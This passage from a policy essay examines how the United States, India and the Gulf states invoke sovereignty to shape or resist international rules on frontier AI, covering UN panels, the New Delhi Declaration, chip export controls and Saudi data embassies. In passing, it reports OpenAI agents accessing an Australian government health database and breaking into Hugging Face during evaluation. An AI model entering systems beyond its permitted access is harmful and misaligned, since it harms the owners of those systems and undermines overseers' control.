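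Sovereignty is a weak objection to a panel whose reports must be non-prescriptive, since a state can ignore any report it dislikes. The administration was more likely worried about what would follow a report. UN member states set up a scientific panel on climate change in 1988 and signed a climate treaty in 1992, and an American official who regretted the treaty might well want to stop the next such panel. That would be a sensible tactic for a government that has already decided against common rules, but it does not show that a report violates anyone's sovereignty.

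The delegate's complaint about the UN's mandate is more precise, but it still leaves room for the UN to work on AI. She told the UN to concentrate on its core missions and listed international peace and security first. If AI can threaten international peace, it falls within those missions. France treated AI as a security issue in September 2026, when it called a Security Council meeting on frontier AI and argued that such systems spread dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

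The American position had little support among allies. Australia, Canada, Israel and South Korea joined an EU statement welcoming the Panel. Spain's delegate replied that AI creates an interdependence that calls for frameworks "that no State can build by itself".

### "Real AI sovereignty" and "innovation sovereignty"

Later that month, Kratsios gave the fullest account of the American position in a speech at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, whose declaration the United States endorsed. He said that AI governance has to serve the needs of particular people "and so it must be local" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He told governments not to join international efforts that were "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination".

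That choice leaves out ordinary treaties that serve all their members. Two governments that each fear the other's unsafe AI project might both prefer a shared limit to none, because each would get the other's restraint. Anyone who calls this a sacrifice of self-determination would have to say the same of every trade agreement.

Kratsios then used sovereignty in a second sense, saying that "real AI sovereignty" means owning and using the best available technology for the benefit of one's people. He argued that no country can build every component itself, so a government should buy the best ones now while its own companies develop theirs. He offered American products through the administration's American AI Exports Program, with financing and technical volunteers for developing countries. Sovereign AI in this sense is a capability rather than a legal right, so a country can run American chips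 in its own data centre and still agree to have its models tested to an international standard.

Kratsios also objected on grounds of fairness, saying that policy focused on "speculative risks" entrenches established companies and isolates developing countries. This is plausible for rules that apply to every company, since a start-up in Nairobi can less easily afford a compliance department than Google can, but much less plausible for a limit on frontier AI. Kratsios told the same audience that the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure that year. A threshold high enough to cover only such projects would exempt the start-up.

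Kratsios accepted regulation at home. The administration wanted a national framework to protect children, intellectual property and workers and to prevent censorship, and it favored rules for particular sectors and uses. Local rules suit these matters, which are mostly local. But a medical regulator can check a diagnostic tool, and a bank regulator can check a credit model, without anyone examining whether the general-purpose system underneath might escape its developer's control, and Kratsios did not say who would examine that.

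In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic growth, broadened the meaning of "sovereignty" further at a Washington summit of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on technology supply chains. He presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity there. According to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026), he contrasted "digital sovereignty", in which a country tries to control every layer of its technology, with "innovation sovereignty", which is measured by "the ability to contribute to tomorrow's breakthroughs".

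Under Helberg's definition, the United States has a great deal of sovereignty and Paraguay, which had voted with it in February, has very little, although the two are equally sovereign under the Charter. His definition also makes the argument from sovereignty the same as the argument from innovation. If being sovereign means being able to innovate, then saying that a rule infringes a country's sovereignty adds nothing to saying that it slows the country's research. Someone who thinks a certain kind of research should go slower then has no separate objection about sovereignty to answer.

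### Trump's "globalist scheme"

The American position met much more opposition in September 2026. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked AI companies to improve their models more slowly, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the call (Roytburg, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, 2026). Jensen Huang of Nvidia called the fears overblown. Shortly before the General Assembly's annual debate, the leaders of more than 20 countries urged binding safety measures for advanced AI in an appeal that neither the United States nor China signed (AFP, *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI*, 2026).

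On 22 September Trump told the Assembly that his country was completely opposed to any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI. "Globalist" is a word for people who supposedly put the world's interests, or their own, above the nation's, so Trump was implicitly accusing supporters of global governance of undermining national sovereignty. But the reasons he gave were innovation and leadership, much as in Paris. He said he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution". *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* (Kovac, 2026) summarises his other point as whoever masters the technology first wins.

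Trump also attacked the people giving the warnings, saying they were the same ones who had predicted that global warming would kill everyone within 12 years. Borenstein (2026), in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, traces the figure to a 2018 UN report about breaching 1.5 degrees of warming, which did not predict that everyone would die. The people warning about AI are also a different group. They include Altman and Amodei, who make their living from AI and were scheduled to speak about its dangers at the Security Council the next day.

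Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that the United States would still watch AI closely through its Department of Justice. Roytburg describes an earlier social media post in which Trump called the existential threat a "hoax" but boasted of the government's criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. The administration had already used some of that power when the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and the government held up the release of Anthropic's Mythos model. By defending such power at home while refusing any to the UN, Trump is claiming exclusive authority to regulate AI, not defending American companies' freedom to develop whatever they like.

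Kratsios returned to the Security Council on 23 September and said that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation. This leaves room for dialogue, a softer position than the February vote against a panel of scientists. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, argues that the White House and its allies are nearly alone in wanting AI to speed up without ground rules from governments. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) contrasts the American position with that of China, which does not oppose oversight within the UN. But the United States can still prevent a global limit on its own, because so many of the companies the limit would have to cover are American.

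Of the four grounds, the United States has cited innovation most consistently, from Paris to New York. Sovereignty became prominent only in September 2025, seven months after Vance refused to sign the Paris statement, so it is unlikely to be the source of the policy, though officials may well believe in it. The United States would probably still reject a treaty that fully respected its sovereignty, one that required the Senate's consent and gave no power to add rules later, if the treaty slowed American companies but not their Chinese competitors.

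### Does the argument work for risks that cross borders?

Whatever its origin, the argument from sovereignty deserves an answer, because other governments can use it too. Kratsios never set it out step by step, but the New Delhi speech contains more or less this:

1. Rules for AI should answer to the needs and interests of a particular people.
2. International bodies do not answer to any particular people.
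3. So international bodies should have no authority over AI.

The first premise is appealing for many uses of AI. For example, Indians and Americans may reasonably want different rules on what a chatbot can say about religion, and neither needs the other's permission to set them.

The second premise is true of an official in Geneva whom no voter can remove, but much less true of a treaty, which needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate, more than an ordinary law requires. A limit adopted by treaty would be about as accountable to the American people as their own statutes are. So the premises count against bodies that can impose rules on a country without its agreement, and the United States can veto any rules that the Security Council tries to impose.

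The argument is harder to defend for risks that reach other countries. On the day Kratsios spoke in September 2026, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Australians are also a particular people, so by the first premise, whoever makes the rules that protect them from American AI agents should be accountable to them. But Australians do not vote in American elections. If the US government alone decides how carefully OpenAI must test its agents, the people whose records are at stake have no say in the decision. Kratsios's premise therefore supports some rule that both governments have agreed on.

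An American official could reasonably argue that Australia can deal with a data breach under its own laws, by securing its databases, prosecuting intruders and keeping OpenAI out of its market. The argument holds only if Washington does not treat the penalties as foreign pressure on American companies. These laws would not be enough in a catastrophe, because there may be nobody left to sue and Australia cannot keep out an engineered pandemic by regulating its own market.

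An accident in an American laboratory would hurt Americans too, as the official might add, and this gives their government a strong reason to be careful. But Americans are only about 4 per cent of the world's population. A government that counted only its own citizens would leave out the other 96 per cent of a global disaster's victims, while still counting the profits and military advantage its country gained. It would therefore accept more risk than one that had to answer to everybody exposed.

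Another reply is that the risk is not real, or is too speculative to regulate. If so, local rules are enough and Kratsios's conclusion holds in practice. But the dispute is then about evidence, which appealing to sovereignty cannot settle. Bengio told the Council in September 2026 that AI operating outside human control was a danger that "none can contain alone", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Governments that doubt him need a trusted way to check, but the United States voted against appointing the experts the UN had chosen to assess the evidence.

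Kratsios's warning about tyranny is harder to answer. An international body that could shut down any AI laboratory in the world would have enormous power, and whoever captured it might be more dangerous than the risk it was meant to prevent. This is a good reason to avoid such a body, but a much weaker reason to avoid a narrow agreement in which governments accept the same limit and check each other's compliance. Bengio argued in 2025 that any agreement would need verification technology because countries may not trust each other. That approach assumes distrust and doesn't require anyone to hand over control.

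### The exception for biological weapons

The Trump administration has already called for international verification to address one catastrophic risk, biological weapons. In his General Assembly speech of September 2025, the day before Kratsios rejected central control, Trump proposed an AI system to verify compliance with the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. The system would also help stop risky research on man-made pathogens, and Trump hoped that the UN could "play a constructive role", according to *President Trump Addresses the United Nations*, a dwkcommentaries blog post.

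The Convention has no inspection system, and the United States rejected a proposed one in 2001. Any serious system would require inspecting the work of laboratories inside member states, including American laboratories, which is far more intrusive than a yearly report by 40 experts. Trump evidently did not think such a system conflicted with national self-determination, perhaps because the United States had joined the treaty by choice and a pathogen released elsewhere could kill Americans.

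Both reasons could apply to AI, since the United States could choose to join a treaty on it, and a system that escaped its developer in another country could harm Americans. AI also overlaps with biological weapons, because one of the main fears about frontier models is that they could help someone make a pathogen. Trump's proposal would use AI for inspections without subjecting AI to them, so accepting it would not commit the United States to any limit on its models. But if the UN may help check whether a laboratory is making a biological weapon, it is not obvious why sovereignty should stop it from helping to check whether a model can design one.

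The more likely reason the United States treats AI and biological weapons differently is that it leads in AI and intends to stay ahead. It gave up its biological weapons program in 1969, so it loses nothing if inspectors enforce the ban on every country. The other international arrangements that American officials favor also place little burden on the leading country: regimes that foster AI, industry-written standards for AI agents, and a narrow deal with China on reporting AI incidents.

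## What right does India assert?

On AI, India believes in "the right of each nation, to shape its eco-system", its foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, told the UN General Assembly on 26 September 2026, four days after Trump's "globalist scheme" speech. A nation would do this with its own models and deployment strategies, in line with its own goals, according to Business Standard's *Nations should shape own AI ecosystems, says EAM Jaishankar at UNGA* (2026). India has many engineers and AI users but no model that competes with the best American and Chinese ones, so its government has reasons to want both foreign help and freedom from foreign rules.

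### What Jaishankar claimed

In that sentence, Jaishankar made two of the five claims. A right to develop one's own models is the freedom to develop. Governments shape an industry mostly through laws and budgets, so he was also claiming authority to regulate. It is less clear that he meant *exclusive* authority. A country can shape its chemical industry while a treaty forbids it to make nerve gas, and his sentence is compatible with a similar arrangement for AI. China's position paper of July 2026 used a stronger phrase, the right "to independently choose" a path.

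Jaishankar made two more claims in passages that were not only about AI. He said that "non-market practices and market denial" undermine the Global South's right to industrialise. Diplomats often use "non-market practices" for Chinese subsidies, and "market denial" could cover an American refusal to sell chips, though he named neither country. IANS's *Jaishankar backs national control over AI at UN* (2026) reports that he also said "large sections of humanity cannot be excluded" from international decisions. India, which has long wanted a permanent seat on the Security Council, makes this claim to an equal say about far more than AI. He also presented India as a partner that would bring AI to the Global South.

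He attached only one condition to the right, that a nation's AI should fit its own goals, which each nation judges for itself. He blamed AI for sharpening bias and weakening mutual respect. Neither Business Standard nor IANS reports that he mentioned catastrophic risk or a system that no nation should build, although the Security Council had discussed frontier AI three days earlier.

Jaishankar was more cautious at a smaller meeting that week on AI and maritime security, which he chaired with Greece's foreign minister. He said governments should anticipate AI's consequences and "mitigate its risks", and warned that autonomous systems at sea leave less time for decisions and make it harder to know who is responsible for an attack (IANS's *EAM Jaishankar calls for harnessing AI potential, mitigating emerging risks* (2026)). He called for transparency, confidence-building, technical cooperation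 and the use of existing international law, but did not ask for any new limit.

### From Paris to New Delhi

In 2025 India had put more weight on common rules. It co-chaired the Paris summit with France that February and signed the statement that Vance refused to sign. Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke there of the need for governance and standards that "address risks, and build trust" and take account of interdependence across borders. A senior Indian diplomat, George (2025), reminded the Security Council of these remarks in September, in *UNSC Open Debate on 'Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security'*. Kratsios based his argument in the same debate on the independence of nations, whereas George appealed to their interdependence, which is a reason to have international standards.

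George also told the Council that access to technologies "for developmental uses must not be restricted". This claim against obstruction is narrower than China's because it leaves other uses open to restriction. Developmental uses are hard to separate from other uses of a general-purpose model, since the same system can help both hospital staff and hackers.

India had already used the language of rights in July 2025, when it joined a statement by the leaders of BRICS, a group of emerging economies that also includes China, Russia and Brazil. The leaders supported the right of all countries to benefit from AI and "to establish their own regulatory frameworks within their jurisdictions". They also wanted countries to "foster technological autonomy", as quoted in The Guardian Nigeria's *BRICS leaders seek governance framework for inclusive access to AI*. India and China had therefore both endorsed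 most of Jaishankar's sentence more than a year before he spoke it. D'Auria reports that the leaders called their text a declaration on the global governance of AI, and they evidently thought that national regulation and global governance were compatible.

India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026. It was the first of the series held in the Global South. Before the summit, the Permanent Mission of India to the UN argued that most future AI users will be in emerging and developing economies, so the needs of those economies must shape AI worldwide. This argument would give countries a say in proportion to the number of their people affected. That suits India, the world's most populous country, better than sovereign equality, which gives all states the same standing regardless of population.

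### What is in the New Delhi Declaration?

The summit produced the New Delhi Declaration, and India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has published the final text. It mentions sovereignty once, in the preamble, where the endorsers say they will work to foster shared understanding of how AI could serve humanity "while respecting national sovereignty". The phrase qualifies only that effort, which is unlikely to threaten any country's sovereignty. The endorsers did not affirm a right to develop AI, so the declaration is not evidence that 90 countries recognise one.

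The clause on access comes closer to what Jaishankar later said. In it, governments "recognize the importance" of affordable access to the resources that would enable "all countries to develop, adopt and deploy AI", but this does not oblige them to provide that access. The endorsers then "take note of" a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI. Diplomats use that phrase when they want to neither approve nor reject a text. The Charter is voluntary and non-binding, and promotes access "while respecting national laws". American export controls are national laws, so a government could follow the Charter and still withhold chips.

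The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the declaration. It describes the Charter, a collection of tools for trustworthy AI, a network of scientific institutions and the principles for retraining workers. The endorsers close by looking forward to more "voluntary and non-binding guidelines and principles". But they do not promise to oppose binding rules elsewhere, and they present their work as a complement to existing international initiatives. A government could therefore endorse the declaration and also sign a treaty on frontier AI without contradicting itself.

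The New Delhi Declaration contains almost nothing on severe risk. The words "risk", "safety" and "governance" do not occur in it, and the closest it comes is a line that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". India, China and the United States had all endorsed a declaration at the first summit, in Britain in 2023, that warned of "catastrophic" harm from the most capable models. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, complained that people in the corridors had discussed loss of control and national security with more urgency than ever, but that none of this discussion made it into the official outcome (Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*).

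AI companies' voluntary commitments at the summit did not fill the gap. The companies agreed to publish aggregated data on how people use their systems and to improve how they test models in under-represented languages. The second promise is somewhat relevant to safety, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply with it in a language its developer hardly tested. But the promise was meant to make the models more useful outside English-speaking markets.

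Any bargaining over the declaration's substance must have taken place before 10 February, nine days before the summit. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a revised draft that officials sent to EU governments that day. It already had the phrase on sovereignty, all ten uses of "voluntary" and the same thin sentence on security as the final text. Afterwards the drafters corrected some grammar, removed a blank for the number of countries and added the list of endorsers.

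### How the United States and China could both endorse it

The number of endorsers depends on the date and on whether international organisations are counted. When India released the declaration on 21 February, the state broadcaster reported 88 countries and international organisations (News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026)), which some newspapers reported as 88 countries. The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 89 endorsers, and CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* gives 91. The foreign ministry's list has since grown to 92: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Colombia, Costa Rica and Guatemala were added after the Belgrade copy. Pakistan, Nigeria, South Africa and Turkey are not on the ministry's list.

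The United States and China both endorsed the declaration. ThePrint's *AI Summit ends with 88 nations adopting New Delhi Declaration* (2026) quotes Kratsios repeating at the summit on 20 February, the day before the declaration came out, that "we totally reject global governance of AI". He could endorse the text without retreating from that position because it contains no global governance. The Paris statement had called for more coordination in international governance and for avoiding market concentration, and India's text does neither. It has "industry-led voluntary measures" and policy frameworks "that enable innovation", which is close to what Vance had asked for in Paris. The administration was also trying to sell American AI abroad, and a declaration that encourages every country to adopt AI does not hurt those sales.

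China could support the same text for its own reasons. Access for all countries, respect for sovereignty and a favourable mention of open-source applications all matched what its diplomats had requested since 2023. China did not get a condemnation of chip controls or exclusive groups, but it did not have to accept any restriction on its companies either. As Nolan points out, the declaration does not address the concentration of computing power, about 90 per cent of which is in the United States and China. If India had demanded that the two countries share it, at least one of them would probably have refused to sign.

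Britain's endorsement also suggests that the New Delhi Declaration required little. Britain had refused the Paris statement a year before, and the New Delhi text is vaguer than that statement on global governance and no stronger on national security.

### Does India want room to catch up, or no binding limits?

India may want access to AI and time to catch up, in which case it might accept a binding limit that allowed both. Or it may oppose binding limits on AI in principle, and talk about access because access is popular. The declaration is poor evidence either way, because a host who wants 90 endorsements has to write a text that even the least willing government will accept.

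India's domestic rules support the second reading. Its electronics ministry's AI governance guidelines, published in November 2025, include a principle called "Innovation over Restraint" and rely on existing laws and voluntary measures instead of a new AI act. India has also been wary of the UN's Scientific Panel. In *Interactive dialogue by the co-chairs of the Independent International Scientific Panel*, India's ambassador, Parvathaneni (2026), told the co-chairs that risks should not be their sole focus, that benefits for developing countries deserve equal attention, and that the Panel should avoid "policy prescription". The last demand only repeats the Panel's mandate. The request for equal attention would be reasonable for a report on AI in general, but a group that has to find out whether a technology could cause a catastrophe cannot do so by spending half its time on benefits such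 as better crop yields.

India's votes on military AI are harder to interpret. In 2023 it was one of a few states to vote against the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, but a year later it supported resolution 79/239 on military AI. Both resolutions were mainly requests for governments' views, so the burden on India cannot explain the difference. India objected in 2023 because it wanted the discussion to stay in the Geneva talks on conventional weapons, where states decide by consensus and cannot outvote India. George, too, insisted on "appropriate forums", while supporting collective efforts to "appropriately regulate" the development and use of military AI.

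*India’s Priorities Paper for 81st UNGA*, which the Permanent Mission of India wrote for the Assembly session that began in September 2026, shows the same concern. India calls its approach to AI MANAV, an acronym that spells a Hindi word for "human" and whose N stands for national sovereignty. The mission will argue for the "primacy of Member States" in building an AI framework. The paper does not specify whom they should have primacy over, but companies, experts and UN officials are the obvious candidates. A treaty would satisfy this principle because member states write treaties.

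The best evidence for the first reading is Modi's speech to the G7 on 17 June 2026 (Embassy of India, Kathmandu, *English Translation of Prime Minister's statement during the G7 Summit*, 2026). He asked for common standards and testing frameworks for AI, and named civil aviation and shipping as fields where the world has created "common global rules, benefiting all countries". Many of those rules are binding. Each state is sovereign over its own airspace, but other states can turn away aircraft that fall below the agreed minimum standards. Someone who objected to binding limits on principle would be unlikely to choose these examples. However, Modi applied the comparison to "AI deployment", and rules that start at deployment would have applied too late for the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face that summer while still under evaluation.

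In the same speech Modi said that "democratic nations should have access" to frontier models, to protect their critical infrastructure. The United States had issued its order on Anthropic's models five days earlier, so he probably had a concrete case in mind. Limiting the request to democracies seems to conflict with Jaishankar's "each nation", but the two are consistent if every country may build AI and only democracies have a claim on other countries' best models. That position would put India at odds with China, which wants equal rights for all countries regardless of their social systems. India had joined the American-led Pax Silica partnership in February.

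India's domestic position helps explain why access matters so much to it. Its national programme offers computing power, nearly 300 open-source models and over 2,000 datasets, according to the Permanent Mission of India. These are useful for building services in Indian languages, but they do not replace a frontier model for defending the power grid against an attacker who has one. India also expects over $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology within two years, Nolan reports, much of it from Indian conglomerates and some from American companies. It therefore has more to lose from being cut off than from a ceiling set well above anything it can build.

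On balance, the first reading fits better. India's record on weapons treaties supports it: India refused the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to the rest, but joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which binds every member equally and requires inspections. Still, no Indian official proposed a ceiling on frontier AI in any of these speeches, and India's conditions for accepting one could be a problem. In climate talks, according to the priorities paper, it insists on "common but differentiated responsibilities", meaning that richer countries should do more. A looser emissions target for India still leaves the world better off if others cut enough, but under a looser AI limit for latecomers, one exempt country could eventually build the system that everyone else had agreed not to build. India could catch up safely under a single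 ceiling, though, if the leading countries stopped there and waited.

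## Do the Gulf states claim a right to AI, or buy the capacity?

The United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Qatar have said very little about a right to develop AI. The UAE and Saudi Arabia are acquiring the capacity that China and India demand as a right, mostly by buying American chips and inviting foreign companies to run data centres in their territory. The seller sets many of the terms of these deals.

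### What the Gulf governments have said

In October 2024 the UAE's cabinet approved an official position on AI for its diplomats, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Cabinet approves UAE’s stance on AI Policy* (2024). The UAE Government's *UAE Position on AI Policy* (2024) does not use the word "sovereignty", and the only rights it mentions are those of individuals. The government wants to speed up work on "indigenous AI tools", but it presents this as industrial policy rather than as a right. It also considers fair access to AI essential to the development of all nations, but does not say that other countries must provide it.

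In the same text, the UAE does support "international rules that hold nations accountable" for developing AI tools intended to harm or destabilise other countries. Such rules would apply to building a tool as well as using it, which is more than many governments have asked for. But because they depend on intent, they would not cover most accidents with frontier AI. They would not cover the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, because nobody built those agents to harm a country. The UAE also wants "checkpoints within AI tools" so that governments can verify compliance with ethical standards. These might catch an unintentionally dangerous model, but the government does not explain what a checkpoint is.

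The UAE had already called for common rules at the Security Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, where Omran Sharaf, its assistant minister for advanced sciences and technology, told governments to agree on them "before it is too late". He also warned against over-regulation and said that "emerging countries need flexibility and agile regulations". This comes close to claiming a freedom to develop AI, but Sharaf was advising rule-makers and did not dispute their authority.

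Sharaf returned to the Council on 25 September 2025 and, according to the United Nations transcript, asked for strong guardrails and "firm responses by the international community to diversion, proliferation, and misuse". In export control, diversion means passing goods on to someone the seller did not approve. While China complains about export controls, Sharaf was asking other governments to take seriously the offence that American controls exist to prevent.

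Two days later a minister of state, Lana Nusseibeh, gave the UAE's speech to the General Assembly (Nusseibeh (2025), *Statement of the United Arab Emirates*). She supported countries in building technological capacities "while respecting their national values and priorities", according to the United Nations' summary, *United Arab Emirates* (2025). TRENDS MENA's *Use AI to bridge global economic gaps, promote peace* reports that Sharaf made a similar point at an informal meeting of Security Council members, where he called for respect for national and regional differences in developing AI. These statements are probably the nearest the UAE has come to claiming sovereignty over AI. Because national values shape a country's laws, they could be read as faintly claiming exclusive authority to regulate it. But Sharaf also called at the same meeting for an effective international governance framework,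 which he evidently thought compatible with those differences.

Qatar's minister of state for foreign affairs, Sultan bin Saad Al Muraikhi, spoke in the same 2025 Council debate as Sharaf and also claimed no right to AI. He said that AI has no human conscience and called for "clear international norms" to keep decisive decisions under human control.

Saudi statements are similar. In September 2026 the foreign minister, Prince Faisal bin Farhan, stressed respect for state sovereignty and the benefits of AI but treated them as separate subjects, according to Akhbaar 24 (2026), a Saudi news site. He connected sovereignty with the peaceful settlement of disputes, and AI with sustainable development. In June the Saudi ambassador to the UN, Abdulaziz Alwasil, had co-chaired a General Assembly session on the misuse of AI. He asked governments to share expertise and invest in capacity-building so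 that terrorists could not exploit new technologies (Arab News' *Saudi envoy calls for stronger global cooperation against terrorist misuse of AI* (2026)). He justified this request for assistance by the common danger, not by what richer countries owe to poorer ones.

The Gulf states have simple reasons to claim so little. They are rich, so a claim to assistance would sound odd coming from them. A claim against obstruction would have to be directed at the United States, which they want to buy from. China has less to lose by complaining, because American restrictions already apply to it. The Gulf states' silence does not commit them to anything, and they might well claim a right to AI if someone proposed closing their data centres. Still, if they accepted a global limit, they would have fewer past statements to explain away than China or India.

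### American chips and their conditions

The UAE and the United States signed an AI Acceleration Partnership during President Trump's visit in May 2025, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*. On the same visit they unveiled plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, a capacity equal to about five large nuclear reactors. The Emirati company G42 is building the campus, and American companies are to operate data centres there.

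Saudi Arabia signed its own AI partnership with the United States in November 2025. That month the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. Even if every chip needed four kilowatts, including cooling, 35,000 would use 140 megawatts, less than 3 per cent of the Abu Dhabi campus's planned capacity. Filling the campus would therefore require many more chips and further US approvals.

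On 10 July 2026 the United States loosened its controls on exports of Nvidia chips, military equipment and satellites to the UAE, as Freifeld (2026) reported in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs explained in *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) that the exceptions apply only to recipients that the American government has approved by name, correcting some press reports that described the goods as licence-free.

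The text of the rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), supports the lawyers. The Commerce Department moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, whose members get the most favourable treatment under American export law. The department does not currently enforce its licence requirement for the best AI chips against most countries in that group. It kept the requirement for the UAE but exempted particular recipients. The rule contains no figure for how many chips those recipients may buy.

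| Recipient in the UAE | Licence for advanced AI chips | Condition or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Not needed | Does not extend to state-owned companies or government contractors |
| G42 and Core42, two Emirati AI companies | Not needed until 6 April 2027 | Must become US companies by then or apply again |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Not needed | No expiry date |
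| MGX, an Emirati technology investor | Needed | Commerce Department intends to review applications favourably |
| Other companies | Needed | May ask for approval by name; decision due within 30 days |

The UAE's government names G42 among the key players in its AI industry. Under the condition on G42 and Core42, G42 has nine months to become an American company if it wants to be sure of keeping its access to chips. The Commerce Department's rule does not define what would make it American. Whatever the test is, the US government would presumably gain more authority over G42's conduct, and the UAE would have a weaker claim to call its AI sovereign, even though it would still host the chips.

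American controls also apply inside the UAE. The rule covers "transfer (in-country)" as well as export, so a company in Abu Dhabi may need Washington's permission to pass chips to another company in the same city. The Commerce Department keeps an export control officer in the UAE, who works with the local authorities to stop buyers from diverting sensitive goods. Applicants for approval must persuade the department that they can comply with its rules and have done so before. The UAE accepted these controls in return for technology that it could not make itself. A government that insisted on exclusive authority to regulate AI on its territory could hardly have done so.

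The United States gave mainly military reasons for the upgrade. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), it cited the country's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. The rule adds commercial reasons, including more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. The security conditions cover who gets the goods and how they use them. None requires G42 to test a model for dangerous abilities or stop training at a certain size.

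### Data embassies: foreign law on Saudi soil

Saudi Arabia has proposed to go further by hosting data embassies, which are data centres located in one country but under the jurisdiction of another. Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* traces the first to a 2017 agreement between Estonia and Luxembourg. Estonia wanted a safe place abroad for copies of its government records, whereas Saudi Arabia wants to attract foreign customers.

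The Saudi finance minister, Mohammed Al-Jadaan, announced the idea at Davos in January 2025. On 14 April the country's communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law and invited comments for a month, according to Middle East Briefing's *Saudi Arabia Invites Global Feedback on Draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025). DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025) describes three kinds of hub:

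- A **private hub** has a foreign government, the "Guest Country", as its only operator.
- An **extended hub** has an authorised company as its operator, which serves itself or its customers under the Guest Country's laws.
- A **virtual hub** has a local provider as its operator, but a foreign state has jurisdiction over it.

In *Shaping the future of data sovereignty*, the law firm CMS reads the draft law as mainly meant to reassure foreign investors that their data can stay under their home country's jurisdiction. Despite its title, the draft contains no general rules for AI, and Saudi Arabia had not enacted it by May 2026, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*.

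Data embassies would still tie sovereignty to territory, because Saudi Arabia would be using its authority over its own land to let another state's law apply there. But the location of a data centre would no longer show which government's rules apply to it. Kratsios said in New Delhi that AI governance "must be local", yet a private hub outside Riyadh could be governed by the rules of a country thousands of kilometres away.

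This could open a gap in a global risk limit. Suppose Saudi Arabia joins a treaty that caps the computing power used to train a model, and a Guest Country does not. The guest then trains a model above the cap in its private hub. If the treaty obliges members to enforce the cap throughout their territory, Saudi Arabia has to enforce it in a building where it has promised not to apply its own law. If the treaty covers only what falls under each member's jurisdiction, Saudi Arabia may have broken no rule, and the guest has broken none because it never joined.

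Negotiators could close the gap by making the host responsible for every data centre on its soil, whatever it has agreed with a guest. Saudi Arabia would then have to write the cap into its hub agreements. It could also roughly monitor a hub from outside, because a very large training run uses a great deal of electricity over weeks or months. According to Yates, in *Saudi Arabia unveils draft AI law*, the draft law's declared aim is technology "for peaceful purposes". That aim might justify turning away a weapons project, but it would not help with a peaceful project that got out of control.

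### Why Oman joined WAICO and its neighbours did not

Oman signed the founding agreement of WAICO, China's new AI organisation, in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, six days after the United States eased its controls on the UAE. The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar are not on the list of 37 members that SESEC published after the first wave of accessions.

None of the three governments has said it stayed out of WAICO to protect its supply of American chips, and staying out is not among the conditions in the July rule. The UAE did have a reason to be careful, because G42's approval was due to expire the following April. The three also had little to gain from joining, since WAICO's help is meant for poorer countries and President Xi promised Chinese support to developing countries in the Arab League whether or not they joined. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World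 AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that China will fund 5,000 AI research projects over five years under that promise, which also covers Africa, Latin America and much of Asia. A Saudi university might therefore receive Chinese research funding while Humain buys American chips.

### Could a chip supplier make a Gulf state comply?

If the United States wanted the Gulf states to respect a global limit on frontier AI, it could make compliance a condition of supply. For instance, it could require every approved company to report large training runs and to stop at an agreed threshold. The Commerce Department already approves companies by name, sets expiry dates on some approvals and has an officer in the region. The United States would not need a Gulf government to sign a treaty, as long as that government wanted to keep buying.

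This leverage is strongest over planned capacity. A country that has built a small part of a five-gigawatt campus needs years of further chip deliveries, and the money it spends on data centres is largely wasted if the chips don't arrive. Leverage is weaker over chips already delivered, because the supplier cannot easily take them back. The owner will want replacements as they age, but a government determined to finish one dangerous project could do it with the chips it had.

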